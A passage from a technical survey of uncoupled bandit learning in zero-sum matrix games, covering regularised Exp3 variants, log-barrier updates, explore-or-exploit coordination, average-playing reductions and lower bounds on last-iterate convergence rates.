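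These requirements almost fix the schedules. Let η = t^(−p) and τ = t^(−q), with p + q at most 1. The noise keeps the players at a distance of order √(η/τ) = t^(−(p−q)/2) from the regularised equilibrium, which itself has a gap of order t^(−q). The best compromise is p = 3/4 and q = 1/4, which makes both errors of order t^(−1/4). This estimate assumes that the players track the regularised equilibrium as it moves, and that no run of bad estimates takes them far from it. Most of the difficulty in proving convergence rates is in justifying these two assumptions.

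### Exp3-IX with an entropy term

The 2023 paper by Cai and colleagues gave the first convergence rate for the last iterate when uncoupled players see only their own payoffs. Its rule for matrix games modifies Exp3-IX. Written for a row player with A actions who starts from the uniform strategy, round t consists of these steps:

1. Set the learning rate ηₜ = t^(−5/8), the implicit exploration γₜ = t^(−3/8) and the regularisation τₜ = t^(−1/8).
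2. Draw an action from the current strategy and observe its loss. The loss may itself be random, as long as it lies between 0 and 1 and averages to the matrix entry.
3. Estimate the loss of the action played as loss/(pᵢ + γₜ), and the loss of every other action as 0.
4. Add τₜ ln pᵢ to the estimate of every action, played or not.
5. Choose the new strategy P that minimises Σᵢ Pᵢgᵢ + KL(P, old strategy)/ηₜ, where gᵢ is the result of step 4, among strategies that give every action probability at least 1/(A(t + 1)²).

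Step 3 is the Exp3-IX estimate. Step 4 is the entropy term, and it makes rare actions look better: an action with probability 0.01 receives a bonus of 4.6τₜ, and one with probability 0.5 only 0.69τₜ. When the lower limit in step 5 does not bind, the step makes each new probability proportional to

pᵢ^(1 − ηₜτₜ) × exp(−ηₜ × estimated loss of i),

which is the usual Exp3 update except for the exponent on pᵢ. In matching pennies the exponent multiplies the log-odds by 1 − ηₜτₜ before the player reacts to the new loss.

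The lower limit on probabilities matters more for the proof than for how the learners play. The entropy term contains ln pᵢ, which has no lower bound, so a vanishing probability would make the term arbitrarily large. The limit keeps the term's size to at most ln(At²), but it forces almost no exploration. With two actions, the minimum probability in round 100 is 0.00005, and the minimum probabilities for one action add up to less than 1 over an infinite game.

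With the coins from the earlier example (both heads, then tails against heads, then both heads), the strategies after three rounds are x = 0.352 and y = 0.429, which gives a duality gap of 0.22. Exp3 with η = 0.5 reached a gap of 0.68 on the same coins. The pull weakens over time, removing 59% of the log-odds in round 2, 44% in round 3 and only a thousandth in round 10,000.

To prove a rate, Cai and colleagues follow the KL divergence Dₜ between the players' strategies and the equilibrium of the game regularised with the current τₜ. Up to constants and logarithms, one round gives

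Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηₜτₜ)Dₜ + Aηₜ² + estimation errors + movement of the equilibrium.

The factor 1 − ηₜτₜ equals 1 − t^(−3/4), so an error takes about t^(3/4) rounds to fade, and each kind of error accumulates over roughly that many rounds. The table shows how much each kind contributes to Dₜ under this rule and under a variant that drops γ and uses ηₜ = t^(−1/2) and τₜ = t^(−1/6).

| Source of error | Rule with implicit exploration | Variant without it |
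|---|---|---|
| Size of the steps | t^(−1/2) | t^(−1/3) |
| Implicit exploration understates the player's own loss | t^(−1/4) | none |
| Luck in the estimate of the player's own loss | t^(−1/4) | zero on average |
| Luck in the estimates for the equilibrium strategy | t^(−1/4) | zero on average |
| Movement of the regularised equilibrium as τₜ falls | t^(−1/4) | t^(−1/3) |

Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance between two strategies by a multiple of the square root of their KL divergence. The gap is therefore at most of order √Dₜ + τₜ, apart from logarithms. For the main rule both terms are t^(−1/8), and the bound holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, up to a constant multiple of δ:

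gap in round t is at most of order √A × ln(At/δ)^(3/2) × t^(−1/8).

Both terms are t^(−1/6) for the variant, but that rate holds only for the expected gap. The variant relies on errors cancelling across runs, so the gap in a single run can be much larger.

These rates are slow. Halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds at t^(−1/8) and 64 times as many at t^(−1/6). The logarithm weakens the bound further. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the bound for a game with two actions per player would not drop below 1, the largest possible gap, until after 10²¹ rounds.

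Actual play in matching pennies should be far better than that. In round 10,000, η is 0.0032 and τ is 0.32, so the noise balance D ≈ η/(4τ) gives 0.0025, which corresponds to a gap of 0.035 to 0.05. Two ordinary Exp3 players with a rate tuned for 10,000 rounds end the same game with an average D of about 0.35. Matching pennies is a favourable case for the rule, though, because its regularised equilibrium is the same as its true equilibrium. In the lopsided version, the equilibrium regularised with τ = 0.32 has a gap of 0.08 even without noise.

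### A two-step update with unbiased estimates

Implicit exploration causes part of the shortfall from t^(−1/4), and the moving equilibrium causes the rest. Uncoupled Regularized EXP3, which Fiegel and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids both by keeping Exp3's plain importance-weighted estimate and holding τ fixed for the whole game.

Its learning rate is ηₜ = 2/(τ(t + 1)). In matching pennies, the player starts each round by multiplying its log-odds by 1 − τηₜ = 1 − 2/(t + 1). It plays the resulting strategy, then makes an ordinary Exp3 update from it. With more actions, the multiplication becomes a weighted geometric average of the current strategy and the uniform one. Cai and colleagues' rule makes both changes in a single update.

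Working back through the rounds gives the strategy in closed form. In round t, the log-odds of heads are

a = −(1/τ) × Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ wᵢ × (estimated loss of heads − estimated loss of tails in round i),  wᵢ = 2i/(t(t + 1)).

The weights wᵢ add up to nearly 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the past estimates in which later rounds count for more. The player responds to this average with a fixed sensitivity of 1/τ.

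The falling-rate version of Exp3 has the same form, with equal weights and τ replaced by 1/(tηₜ), which is 1.7/√t in matching pennies. The average of t noisy estimates also has an error of order 1/√t, so the error in the log-odds stays at the constant level found earlier for one learner facing a fair coin. With a fixed τ, the error in the log-odds is of order 1/(τ√t) and tends to zero.

Fiegel and colleagues turn this into a theorem about Dₜ, which here is the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium before the first step of round t. Averaged over the players' draws,

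Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − τηₜ)Dₜ + ηₜ²(A + B)/2.

The last term comes from the same bound on the squared estimates as in Exp3's regret proof. With ηₜ = 2/(τ(t + 1)), induction gives

average of Dₜ ≤ 2(A + B)/(τ²t).

In the step from t to t + 1, substituting the bound for Dₜ and factoring out 2(A + B)/τ² leaves 1/t − 2/(t(t + 1)) + 1/(t + 1)², which is at most 1/t − 1/(t(t + 1)) = 1/(t + 1).

By Pinsker's inequality, in round T the strategies are within order 1/(τ√T) of the regularised equilibrium, which has a gap of order τ itself. Setting τ = 1/(τ√T) gives τ = T^(−1/4), and both errors are then of order T^(−1/4). With the constants included, Fiegel and colleagues use τ = ((A + B)/T)^(1/4) × √(2/ln(AB)) and prove that the root-mean-square gap in round T is at most

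3√2 × ((A + B)/T)^(1/4) × √ln(AB).

They also prove that uncoupled players cannot guarantee a better order. With two actions per player and T = 10,000, τ is 0.17 and the bound is 0.71. The bound falls to 0.1 after about 25 million rounds.

The rate holds only near the horizon T. With τ = T^(−1/4), the bound in an earlier round t is of order T^(1/4)/√t. In a game of 10,000 rounds, that is at least 1 until round 100. If the players continue past T, the noise keeps shrinking but the bias stays. In the lopsided game with τ = 0.17, the regularised equilibrium is about (0.301, 0.429) and has a gap of 0.064, so the players' gap approaches 0.064 rather than zero.

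The obvious remedy is to let τ fall as t^(−1/4) during play, but Fiegel and colleagues could not prove that this converges. The regularised equilibrium approaches a true one as τ falls, but sometimes too slowly when a player's equilibrium strategy gives an action zero probability. The rule's long memory makes this worse, because it takes about t/2 rounds to erase an error. The best bound that Cai and colleagues have on the movement of the regularised equilibrium is of order 1/t per round, ignoring logarithms, which over t/2 rounds allows a shift that does not shrink with t. The 2023 schedules avoid the problem by erasing errors within t^(3/4) rounds, but they add more noise.

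### The log-barrier

The 2026 algorithm by Fiegel and colleagues makes τ fall during play, and the bound holds in every round. It replaces entropy with the log-barrier, −Σᵢ ln pᵢ, both in the term it adds to the game and in the measure of how far a strategy moves in one update. The schedules are the ones from the balance above, apart from a logarithm and a head start of T₀ rounds:

ηₜ = η(t + T₀)^(−3/4),  τₜ = τ ln((t + T₀)/δ)(t + T₀)^(−1/4).

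Under Exp3 a loss changes the logarithm of an action's probability. Under the log-barrier it changes the reciprocal:

new 1/pᵢ = (1 − ηₜτₜ)/pᵢ + ηₜ × (estimated loss of i) + λ,

where λ is the same for every action and makes the probabilities add up to 1. When an action with loss 1 comes up, its estimated loss is 1/pᵢ, the same size as the reciprocal it adjusts. The update therefore multiplies 1/pᵢ by about 1 + ηₜ, however small pᵢ is. Take pᵢ = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.1 and no regularisation. The log-barrier player lowers the probability from 0.01 to about 0.0091. The Exp3 player multiplies the action's weight by exp(−0.1/0.01), or exp(−10), and its probability drops below one in a million.

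The estimate is the same in both cases and still has unbounded variance. What changes is the scale on which it acts. The squared effect of one round's estimate on the strategy is, up to a factor of ηₜ²,

- Σᵢ pᵢ × (estimate of i)² = loss²/p for entropy, where p is the probability of the action played;
- Σᵢ pᵢ² × (estimate of i)² = loss² for the log-barrier.

With entropy regularisation, this quantity has a bounded average but no maximum, so Fiegel and colleagues could bound the 2025 rule's gap only on average. With the log-barrier, the same quantity never exceeds 1 for either player in any round of any run.

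The log-barrier's pull also grows much faster near the boundary than the entropy term's. At x = 0.01, the entropy term adds 4.6τ to the payoff of heads relative to tails, and the log-barrier adds 99τ.

To let τ fall, the proof tracks the expected losses instead of the distance to the regularised equilibrium. Let F be the list of expected losses for both players' actions (for the column player, 1 minus its expected win), and let F_τ be the same list with −τ/pᵢ added to each entry. At the regularised equilibrium, each player's entries in F_τ are all equal. Let d be the smallest value of √Σᵢ pᵢ²(F_τ,ᵢ − c)² when one constant c is chosen for each player. d is zero exactly at the regularised equilibrium, but can be computed without knowing that equilibrium. Fiegel and colleagues describe d as a dual norm because it measures payoffs instead of probabilities.

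When τₜ falls by a fraction of about 1/(4t), the entries of F_τ change by a known and equally small fraction of the regularisation term. The proof never has to ask how far the equilibrium moved. Fiegel and colleagues illustrate the argument with ordinary gradient descent, where one round gives

d² in round t + 1 ≤ (1 − 2ηₜτₜ) × d² in round t + a multiple of ηₜ²,

on average. With ηₜτₜ = 1/t and ηₜ² of order t^(−3/2), and after allowing for the change in τₜ, this becomes

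d² in round t + 1 ≤ (1 − 1/t) × d² in round t + a multiple of t^(−3/2).

A quantity that obeys this inequality falls as t^(−1/2), so d falls as t^(−1/4), the same rate as τₜ. By a separate lemma, the duality gap is at most 2τK whenever d is at most τ, where K = A + B. The full proof also needs corrections for the log-barrier, because the weights pᵢ² change every round and the probabilities must still sum to 1. Since the noise in each round is bounded by a constant, a version of the Azuma–Hoeffding argument then gives a bound that holds for all rounds at once.

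The theorem states that if both players run the rule with suitable constants, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap in round t ≤ 2Kτ ln((t + T₀)/δ)(t + T₀)^(−1/4)

in every round t. This is the first anytime rate of order t^(−1/4), up to logarithms, for uncoupled players with bandit feedback in matrix games. The dependence on the number of actions is worse than with entropy, K in place of roughly K^(1/4). The constants are also large. With δ = 0.01 and τ = 1, the bound for a 2 × 2 game drops below 1 only after about two billion rounds, and the theorem requires τ to be large. Fiegel and colleagues conjecture that reasonable constants would work in practice.

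They extend the result to games with several moves at the same rate in t, though each update then has to process every decision point of the game. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extends the result to Markov games, where the players' actions also determine which matrix they face next. Zhang assumes that the expected time to get from any state to any other is bounded, whatever fixed strategies the players use. Under that assumption, Cai and colleagues' earlier rate was slightly slower than t^(−1/9). Zhang's rule lowers τ more slowly whenever the players' estimates of future payoffs lag behind, and it needs neither the horizon nor δ. A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so the result covers matching pennies.

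It is not known whether a falling τ requires the log-barrier. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same rate with a regulariser based on squared length. But its players, like those of Dong and colleagues, observe the expected loss L(x, y) of the strategies they choose, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

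### What regularised players give up

Regularisation makes a player less likely to choose the action that has done best so far, which increases the player's regret against an opponent who does not use the same rule. Cai and colleagues bound their rule's regret per round at order t^(−1/8) against any opponent, which allows a total of order T^(7/8), whereas Exp3's total is of order T^(1/2).

For Uncoupled Regularized EXP3, the one-round inequality for a single player gives a bound directly. Sum it over T rounds, divide each round by its learning rate, and the KL terms drop out. The player's expected regret against any fixed action is then at most

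τT ln A + (A/τ) ln(T + 1).

In a game of 10,000 rounds with two actions and τ = 0.17, this is about 1,290, compared with 167 for Exp3. Almost all of it comes from the first term, which accounts for the pull towards uniform play.

A smaller τ lowers the regret but slows convergence. If τ = T^(−r) with r between 1/4 and 1/2, the regret bound is of order T^(1−r) and the gap in round T is at most of order T^(r−1/2). At r = 0.4, for example, these bounds are of order T^0.6 and T^(−0.1). At r = 1/2 the regret bound matches Exp3's up to a logarithmic factor, but the bound on the gap no longer shrinks with T. Hsieh and colleagues found a similar trade-off for OptDA+, and it remains open whether any rule can have both guarantees in full.

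The convergence theorems also require both players to use the rule, because the proofs add the two players' inequalities to cancel the payoff terms. If the opponent runs something else, the row player's inequality contains a term that measures how well the opponent is exploiting the row player, and nothing offsets it. One regularised player is enough in matching pennies without noise, although the theorems do not cover this case. If only the row player has the entropy term, dD/ds = −τa(x − 1/2), which is negative unless x = 1/2, and x cannot stay at 1/2 while y is elsewhere. Both players then spiral in at about half the speed they would if both were regularised.

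A weaker guarantee applies when the opponent's strategy converges. Cai and colleagues call a rule rational if it then converges to a best response, and they cite an argument that every uncoupled and convergent rule is rational. The reason is easiest to see when the opponent's strategy is fixed. The learner sees only its own losses, so it cannot distinguish this opponent from one who has a single action and runs the same rule. Against the single-action opponent, converging to equilibrium means playing a best response. Zhang proves directly that the Markov-game rule is rational.

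Regularised players may also need information about each other before they start. In the 2025 rule of Fiegel and colleagues, τ depends on T, A and B, so each player must know how long the game will last and how many actions its opponent has. The 2023 schedules depend only on the round number, and the 2026 rule needs constants that depend on K and δ.

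## Repairs that coordinate the players or play the average

When two players run Exp3-IX, the version of Exp3 with implicit exploration, the gap of their average strategies shrinks as t^(−1/2). Regularisation changes the learning rule to make the current strategies converge, but the players can instead keep the rule and play the averages. They cannot do this in every round, because Exp3-IX learns from rounds against the opponent's current strategy. They must either set some rounds aside for learning or work out, from payoffs against an average, what the payoffs against the current strategy would have been.

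### Taking turns between learning and playing the average

Simultaneous Explore or Exploit, a 2025 method by Fiegel and colleagues, reserves some rounds for exploring. In those rounds, both players play their current Exp3-IX strategies and update them. In every other round, both play the average of their strategies from the exploring rounds so far, without updating. The probability qₜ of exploring in round t must tend to zero, so that the players use the averages in almost every round. But the qₜ must sum to infinity, or the averages would stop improving.

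Both players have to explore in the same rounds, and one random number is enough to arrange this for the whole game. Before the first round, the players receive the same number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each of them adds up the probabilities q₁ + … + qₜ, adds u, and explores whenever the result reaches a new whole number. With qₜ = 1/√t and u = 0.4, the first eight rounds go as follows:

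| Round | qₜ | Running total plus u | Whole part | Both players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.400 | 1 | explore |
| 2 | 0.707 | 2.107 | 2 | explore |
| 3 | 0.577 | 2.684 | 2 | play averages |
| 4 | 0.500 | 3.184 | 3 | explore |
| 5 | 0.447 | 3.632 | 3 | play averages |
| 6 | 0.408 | 4.040 | 4 | explore |
| 7 | 0.378 | 4.418 | 4 | play averages |
| 8 | 0.354 | 4.771 | 4 | play averages |

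With u = 0.8, they would explore in rounds 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 instead. Over all values of u, the probability of exploring in round t is exactly qₜ. In round 3, for example, the total without u rises from 1.707 to 2.284, so the players explore if u is below 0.293 or at least 0.716, two ranges with a combined length of 0.577. After 10,000 rounds, they have explored 198 or 199 times, whatever u is.

A fixed timetable would synchronise the players just as well, but it would not give a bound that holds in every round, because the exploring rounds would be known in advance and the gap in them could be large. When u is random, any particular late round is unlikely to be an exploring round, so its gap is small on average over u. In a single run, however, exploring rounds never stop occurring, and the gap in them is that of Exp3-IX's current strategies, which need not shrink.

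The rate follows from a short calculation. The gap is at most 1 in an exploring round, so the mean squared gap in round t is at most

qₜ + (mean squared gap of the averages).

With qₜ = 1/√t, the players have explored about 2√t times by round t. After n rounds of Exp3-IX, the averages have a squared gap of order 1/n, up to logarithms, so both terms are of order t^(−1/2), and the root-mean-square gap is of order t^(−1/4). If we only ask for a small expected gap, rare bad rounds matter less, and the best choice is to explore more often, with qₜ = t^(−1/3), which makes both terms of order t^(−1/3). The constants are large, partly because the proof uses loose inequalities. For a 2 × 2 game, the bound on the root-mean-square gap drops below 1 only after about 10¹⁴ rounds.

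### When only one player explores

Suppose instead that each player draws its own u. By round 10,000 each explores in only 1% of rounds, so when one player explores, the other is nearly always playing its average. The argument that turned two regrets into one gap then fails, because it relied on the sum of L(xₜ, yₜ) appearing in both players' regrets with opposite signs. Now the row player's regret contains L(xₜ, ȳₜ) and the column player's contains L(x̄ₜ, yₜ), which do not cancel.

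We can estimate the effect in matching pennies by ignoring noise and letting each learner play whichever side of the coin has earned the higher total payoff against the averages that learner has faced. Each average then responds to the other with a long delay. The resulting equations have a solution in which both averages swing between about 0.05 and 0.95 forever. Each swing takes about 20 times as many exploring rounds as the one before, and the gap of the averages never falls below about 0.39. Small deviations from equilibrium grow, so starting close to it does not help. Both players have low regret in their exploring rounds throughout.

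Fiegel and colleagues have reservations about the method even when the players are synchronised. They concede that players who share a number are not uncoupled in the usual sense. The rounds spent playing averages have no practical use and are there only to meet the requirement that the gap be small in every round. The method also needs the average strategies in almost every round, although avoiding averages is one of the main reasons for wanting last-iterate convergence.

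### Moving gradually from an old run to a new one

The second method in the 2025 paper needs no averages. It builds on Uncoupled Regularized EXP3, which needs the length of the game in advance to set its regularisation strength τ. Restarting with a longer guess each time the game outlasts the current one would send both players back to uniform play and undo the convergence, so Fiegel and colleagues keep the old run going while the new one learns.

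Phase i of their scheme lasts T = 32i × 2^i rounds. In the jth round of a phase, both players use the new run with probability

exp(j/S)/T, where S = 8 × 2^i,

or with certainty once this expression exceeds 1. Otherwise they play another round of the old run. Phase 10, for example, lasts 327,680 rounds. The new run starts with a chance of 1 in 327,680, has a chance of about 0.17% after 52,000 rounds, and takes over completely after about 104,000.

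The probability of using the new run grows exponentially, which keeps its early errors from having much effect. By the time the players use the new run with probability q, it has trained for about Sq rounds, because an exponential grows in proportion to its own sum. Its mean squared gap is inversely proportional to that number of rounds. In each round, the new run adds q times its mean squared gap to the overall mean squared gap, so its contribution stays about constant during the changeover.

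The root-mean-square gap in every round t is at most

30 × ((A + B)/t)^(1/4) × √(ln(AB) × ln t),

where A and B are the numbers of actions. For a 2 × 2 game this falls below 1 after about three billion rounds. The players again need a common u to choose between the runs. If the row player used the new run while the column player used the old one, the payoff terms in their two KL inequalities would not cancel.

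### Playing the average in every round

In the same year, Cai and colleagues found a way to play the average in every round with no shared random number, provided that the players have full-information feedback against mixed strategies. Each player runs a learner that proposes a strategy in every round, but plays the average of all the proposals so far. It then sees ūₜ, the vector of its actions' payoffs against the opponent's average. The payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so ūₜ is the average of the vectors u₁, …, uₜ that the opponent's separate proposals would have produced. The newest one is therefore

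uₜ = t × ūₜ − (t − 1) × ūₜ₋₁.

The player passes this vector to its learner. Here is the calculation for the column player in matching pennies, whose payoff from heads equals the row player's probability of heads:

| Round | Row's learner proposes | Row plays | Column sees for heads | Column recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
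| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7 |

The row player never plays 0.3 or 0.7, but both learners receive the same payoffs as if it had. By induction, the learners propose exactly the strategies they would have played against each other directly, so the players now use the averages of those strategies. A bound on the average iterate of any learner therefore becomes a bound on the last iterate.

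Cai and colleagues apply this to optimistic multiplicative weights, whose own strategies can stay far from equilibrium for an arbitrarily long time in some 2 × 2 games. Its averages have no such delay. With a learning rate of 1/2, the players' gap in a 2 × 2 game is at most 2.8/T in every round T, so it is below 0.1 after 28 rounds. The bound depends on the size of the game only through the logarithm of the number of actions. The bound for Cai and Zheng's earlier accelerated gradient method has the same dependence on T but grows as a power of the number of actions.

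The recovery formula works only if the opponent also plays running averages, counted from the same first round. Suppose the row player instead plays 0.5 for ten rounds and then 0.7. In round 11 the column player recovers 11 × 0.7 − 10 × 0.5 = 2.7, although no payoff in the game exceeds 1. Cai and colleagues suggest that a player track its regret and switch to an ordinary no-regret rule if the regret grows beyond order log T, which cannot happen when everyone uses the reduction. The switch restores the guarantee of order √T against an arbitrary opponent. They describe this safeguard only for players who see whole payoff vectors.

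### Why bandit feedback slows the reduction down

A bandit player sees one noisy number per round instead of ūₜ. If it could still recover uₜ, the last iterate would converge at the same t^(−1/2) rate as Exp3-IX's averages. But the formula multiplies any error in ūₜ by t. In round 100, an estimate made from a single observed payoff of 0 or 1 could be off by up to about 100.

Cai and colleagues respond by keeping the strategies fixed for longer and longer blocks. In block t, each player plays its average strategy mixed with a share 1/t of uniform play for d ln(1/δ) × t⁴ rounds, where d is the larger number of actions and δ is the permitted probability of failure. At the end of the block, each player averages the observed payoffs of each action, applies the recovery formula to these averages, and updates its learner once. In a 2 × 2 game with δ = 0.01, block 10 lasts about 92,000 rounds, and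 each action comes up at least about 4,600 times. The standard error in the payoff of heads is then at most 0.0074, which the formula raises to 0.074.

The length of the blocks comes from how these errors enter the regret. Let Δₜ be the error in block t's payoff vector. The recovered vector is off by tΔₜ − (t − 1)Δₜ₋₁, so when the learner adds up its vectors, the errors cancel except for the latest. The same cancellation, applied to the regret, leaves a sum of terms of the form

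tΔₜ × (change in the learner's strategy from block t to block t + 1),

plus one final error. Optimistic multiplicative weights has a regret bound with a negative term, proportional to the sum of the *squared* changes in strategy. That term absorbs the changes and leaves a sum of (tΔₜ)².

Each action gets at least about t⁴ × 1/t = t³ observations in block t, so Δₜ² is about 1/t³ and (tΔₜ)² is about 1/t. The sum of (tΔₜ)² over N blocks is about ln N, so the total regret is logarithmic and the gap after N blocks is of order 1/N, up to logarithms. Uniform play adds another 1/N to the gap. Since N blocks last about N⁵ rounds, the gap in round T is of order T^(−1/5). This bound holds in every round with high probability.

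Without the cancellation, the proof would have to add up tΔₜ itself. Cai and colleagues say this cruder argument gives a rate of T^(−1/7), although by the same counting, blocks of t⁵ rounds would keep the sum logarithmic and give T^(−1/6). They also say they could not get a rate better than T^(−1/8) by feeding the estimated payoffs directly to the accelerated gradient method. Its proof needs a certain quantity to fall in almost every step, so estimation errors carry over from one step to the next.

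The players rarely change strategies. After a million rounds of a 2 × 2 game with δ = 0.01, they have changed 13 times and are in block 14, which lasts about 354,000 rounds. An opponent who knew a player's strategy could exploit it throughout that block.

Maiti and colleagues can use blocks of about t³ rounds, and so reach a rate of t^(−1/4), because their players observe the exact expected payoff of the strategies they play. In about half the rounds a player uses its average, and in the others it moves a fraction 1/t² of the way towards a test strategy. Comparing the two payoffs and dividing by 1/t² gives the payoff of the test strategy. The division multiplies the noise by t², but the noise comes only from the opponent's equally small moves, so the estimate is still usable. With sampled actions, the noise would have its ordinary size and the division would make the estimate unusable.

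### An earlier coordinated schedule

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021) had already used fixed blocks for Markov games in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent...*. Their method runs optimistic gradient descent separately in every state, while each player slowly updates an estimate of each state's value. The players see only the current state and their own payoffs, so to estimate the payoffs of all their actions, both keep their strategies fixed for L steps, with a little uniform play mixed in, and then update together.

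If a player plays uniformly for a share ε of a block of L steps, each action gets about εL observations. Their average has an error of about 1/√(εL), so an error of ε requires L to be about 1/ε³. To reduce the mean duality gap to ξ, the method needs about 1/ξ² updates with blocks of 1/ξ⁶ steps, or 1/ξ⁸ steps in all. The mean gap therefore falls as T^(−1/8), but only down to an accuracy that the players chose beforehand.

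L also depends on the longest expected time to travel from one state to another, which the players would have to know before they start. In 2023, Cai and colleagues objected to this requirement and to the "unnatural coordination" of simultaneous updates, and their own rule for Markov games needs neither. Two years later, the same four researchers used simultaneous updates after fixed blocks in their reduction. The block lengths depend on d but not on unknown features of the payoffs. If a row player with 2 actions and a column player with 10 each set d to their own number of actions, the column player's blocks would be five times as long, and the recovery formula would give both players wrong payoffs.

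### Whether this is still independent learning

Each method requires the players to have something in common before they start.

| Method | Gap | What the players must have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Explore or exploit | t^(−1/4), root mean square | Round number, random number |
| Gradual changeover | t^(−1/4), root mean square | Round number, random number, both numbers of actions |
| Reduction with blocks | t^(−1/5), high probability | Round number, larger number of actions, δ |
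| Optimistic gradient with blocks | T^(−1/8), mean gap | Block length, which depends on the game |
| Log-barrier rule | t^(−1/4), high probability | Round number, constants that depend on the number of actions and δ |

The first two repairs are not uncoupled under the strict definition in the 2023 paper by Cai and colleagues, which bans shared randomness. Their 2025 paper says that uncoupled players avoid "extensive" coordination and gives shared randomness as an example. By that standard, the reduction is uncoupled, but the 2025 methods of Fiegel and colleagues are not.

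On the other hand, a shared random number carries no information about the game. The players draw it before the first round, and afterwards neither sees what the other does. It also doesn't let them converge faster than the limit for uncoupled players, because the theorem of Fiegel and colleagues covers players who share an initial random number. In matching pennies, the players could even generate such a number themselves, without sending messages or observing anything but their own payoffs. If both toss fair coins for the first 20 rounds, each can tell from its payoffs whether the coins matched, and the 20 results give them a common number accurate to one part in a million. A definition that bans shared randomness but lets players react to their payoffs however they like is therefore hard to apply.

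Each player must know that the other is following the same method and started in the same round, which is also true of the reduction and of the regularised rules. If this condition fails, Exp3-IX still keeps its regret guarantee, which holds against any opponent. But two explore-or-exploit players with different values of u can end up with averages that never converge, and a player using the reduction can recover payoffs that do not exist in the game.

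Whether the shared number matters therefore depends on who runs the players. Someone who trains both sides of a game on one computer can easily supply it, but could also let each side see the other's actions, which makes learning easier still. Two separate parties would have to agree on the number, and if they can do that, they might as well agree on an equilibrium. In their 2026 paper, Fiegel and colleagues describe the explore-or-exploit method as relying on "a coupling of the players", and their log-barrier rule reaches the same t^(−1/4) rate without it. Explore-or-exploit is more general, though, because it works with any learner whose averages converge.

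## The cost of convergence when players cannot see each other

The average strategies of two Exp3-IX players reach a gap of order t^(−1/2), but the best algorithms that make the current strategies converge in every round reach only t^(−1/4). If we ignore constants and logarithms, a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the first rate and 100 million at the second. Fiegel and colleagues argued in 2025 that no algorithm can close this difference while the players see only their own payoffs. A player who stays close to its equilibrium strategy makes the opponent's actions almost equally good, so the opponent learns almost nothing about the game.

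### Two games that look the same at equilibrium

The proof uses a family of 2 × 2 games in which the row player loses either 0 or 1 each round. The table gives its probability of losing 1, where ε is a small number unknown to the players.

| Row player's chance of losing 1 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When ε = 0, the game is a noisy version of matching pennies. The row player loses with probability 2/3 when the coins match and 1/3 when they differ, so it cannot work out the opponent's coin from its own loss.

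Let the column player choose column 1 with probability 1/2 + δ. The row player then loses with probability

1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε in row 1, and 1/2 − δ/3 in row 2.

At δ = 0 both probabilities are 1/2 for every ε, so the column player's equilibrium strategy is an even split in all of these games. The row player's equilibrium strategy is to play row 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.588 for ε = 0.05 and 0.435 for ε = −0.05.

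Suppose the row player does not know whether ε is 0.05 or −0.05. If ε is 0.05 and the row player plays row 1 at most half the time, the column player can win at least 0.525 a round with column 2. If ε is −0.05 and the row player plays row 1 at least half the time, the column player can win at least 0.525 a round with column 1. Any row strategy therefore has a gap of at least |ε|/2 in one of the two games.

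Only the losses in row 1 depend on ε, and only when δ is not zero. If the column player always chooses column 1, the row player loses in row 1 with probability 0.617 or 0.717, depending on the sign of ε. If the column player chooses column 1 with probability 0.6, the two probabilities are 0.523 and 0.543, and the row player needs about 25 times as many plays to tell them apart. If the column player has reached its equilibrium, the two probabilities are equal, so the row player cannot learn the sign of ε however many times it plays.

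### Counting the information

Each play of row 1 gives information of order δ²ε² about ε, measured by the KL divergence between a coin with ε = 0 and one with the true ε, which is about 8δ²ε² near even odds. The row player can guess the sign of ε reliably only when this information, summed over all rounds, reaches order 1.

Suppose the gap in round t is of order t^(−a). With ε near zero, the gap is at least |δ|/3, so δ is also at most of order t^(−a), and the information over T rounds is at most of order

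ε² × (1 + 2^(−2a) + … + T^(−2a)) ≈ ε² T^(1−2a).

The row player can reach a gap of order T^(−a) in round T only if it can detect an ε of that size. When ε = T^(−a), the information is of order T^(1−4a), which stays above a constant only if a is at most 1/4.

When only the averages have to converge, the column player can spend most of the game far from 1/2. Each of those rounds gives information of order ε², so T rounds are enough to detect an ε of order T^(−1/2). Two Exp3 players can keep learning the game because their strategies keep swinging instead of settling.

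If the requirement concerns only the *expected* gap, the column player does better to play column 1 for certain in occasional rounds than to lean slightly to one side in every round. If it does this with probability q and otherwise plays its equilibrium strategy, the deviations add about q/6 to the expected gap and give about 2qε² of information per play of row 1. A constant lean of δ = q/2 adds the same amount to the expected gap but gives only 2q²ε², a hundredth as much when q = 0.01. Playing column 1 for certain with probability t^(−1/3) in round t gives total information of order ε²T^(2/3), enough to detect an ε of order T^(−1/3). This exploration also adds an amount of order T^(−1/3) to the expected gap, so the exponent for the expected gap is 1/3.

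This advantage disappears when the requirement is on the mean *squared* gap. A deviation of size δ then increases that mean in proportion to δ², and the information it gives also grows as δ². Rare large deviations therefore give no more information than constant small ones for the same increase in the mean squared gap, and the exponent is again 1/4.

Fiegel and colleagues' theorem covers both cases. For any p between 0 and 2, no pair of learners can keep

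(average of gapᵖ)^(1/p) below 4^(−1/p)/118 × t^(−1/(2+p))

in all late rounds of every such game, if nobody observes the column player's sampled actions. For the root-mean-square gap (p = 2) the bound is t^(−1/4)/236, and for the expected gap (p = 1) it is t^(−1/3)/472. For p above 2 the exponent stays at 1/4, because those averages are at least as large as the root mean square.

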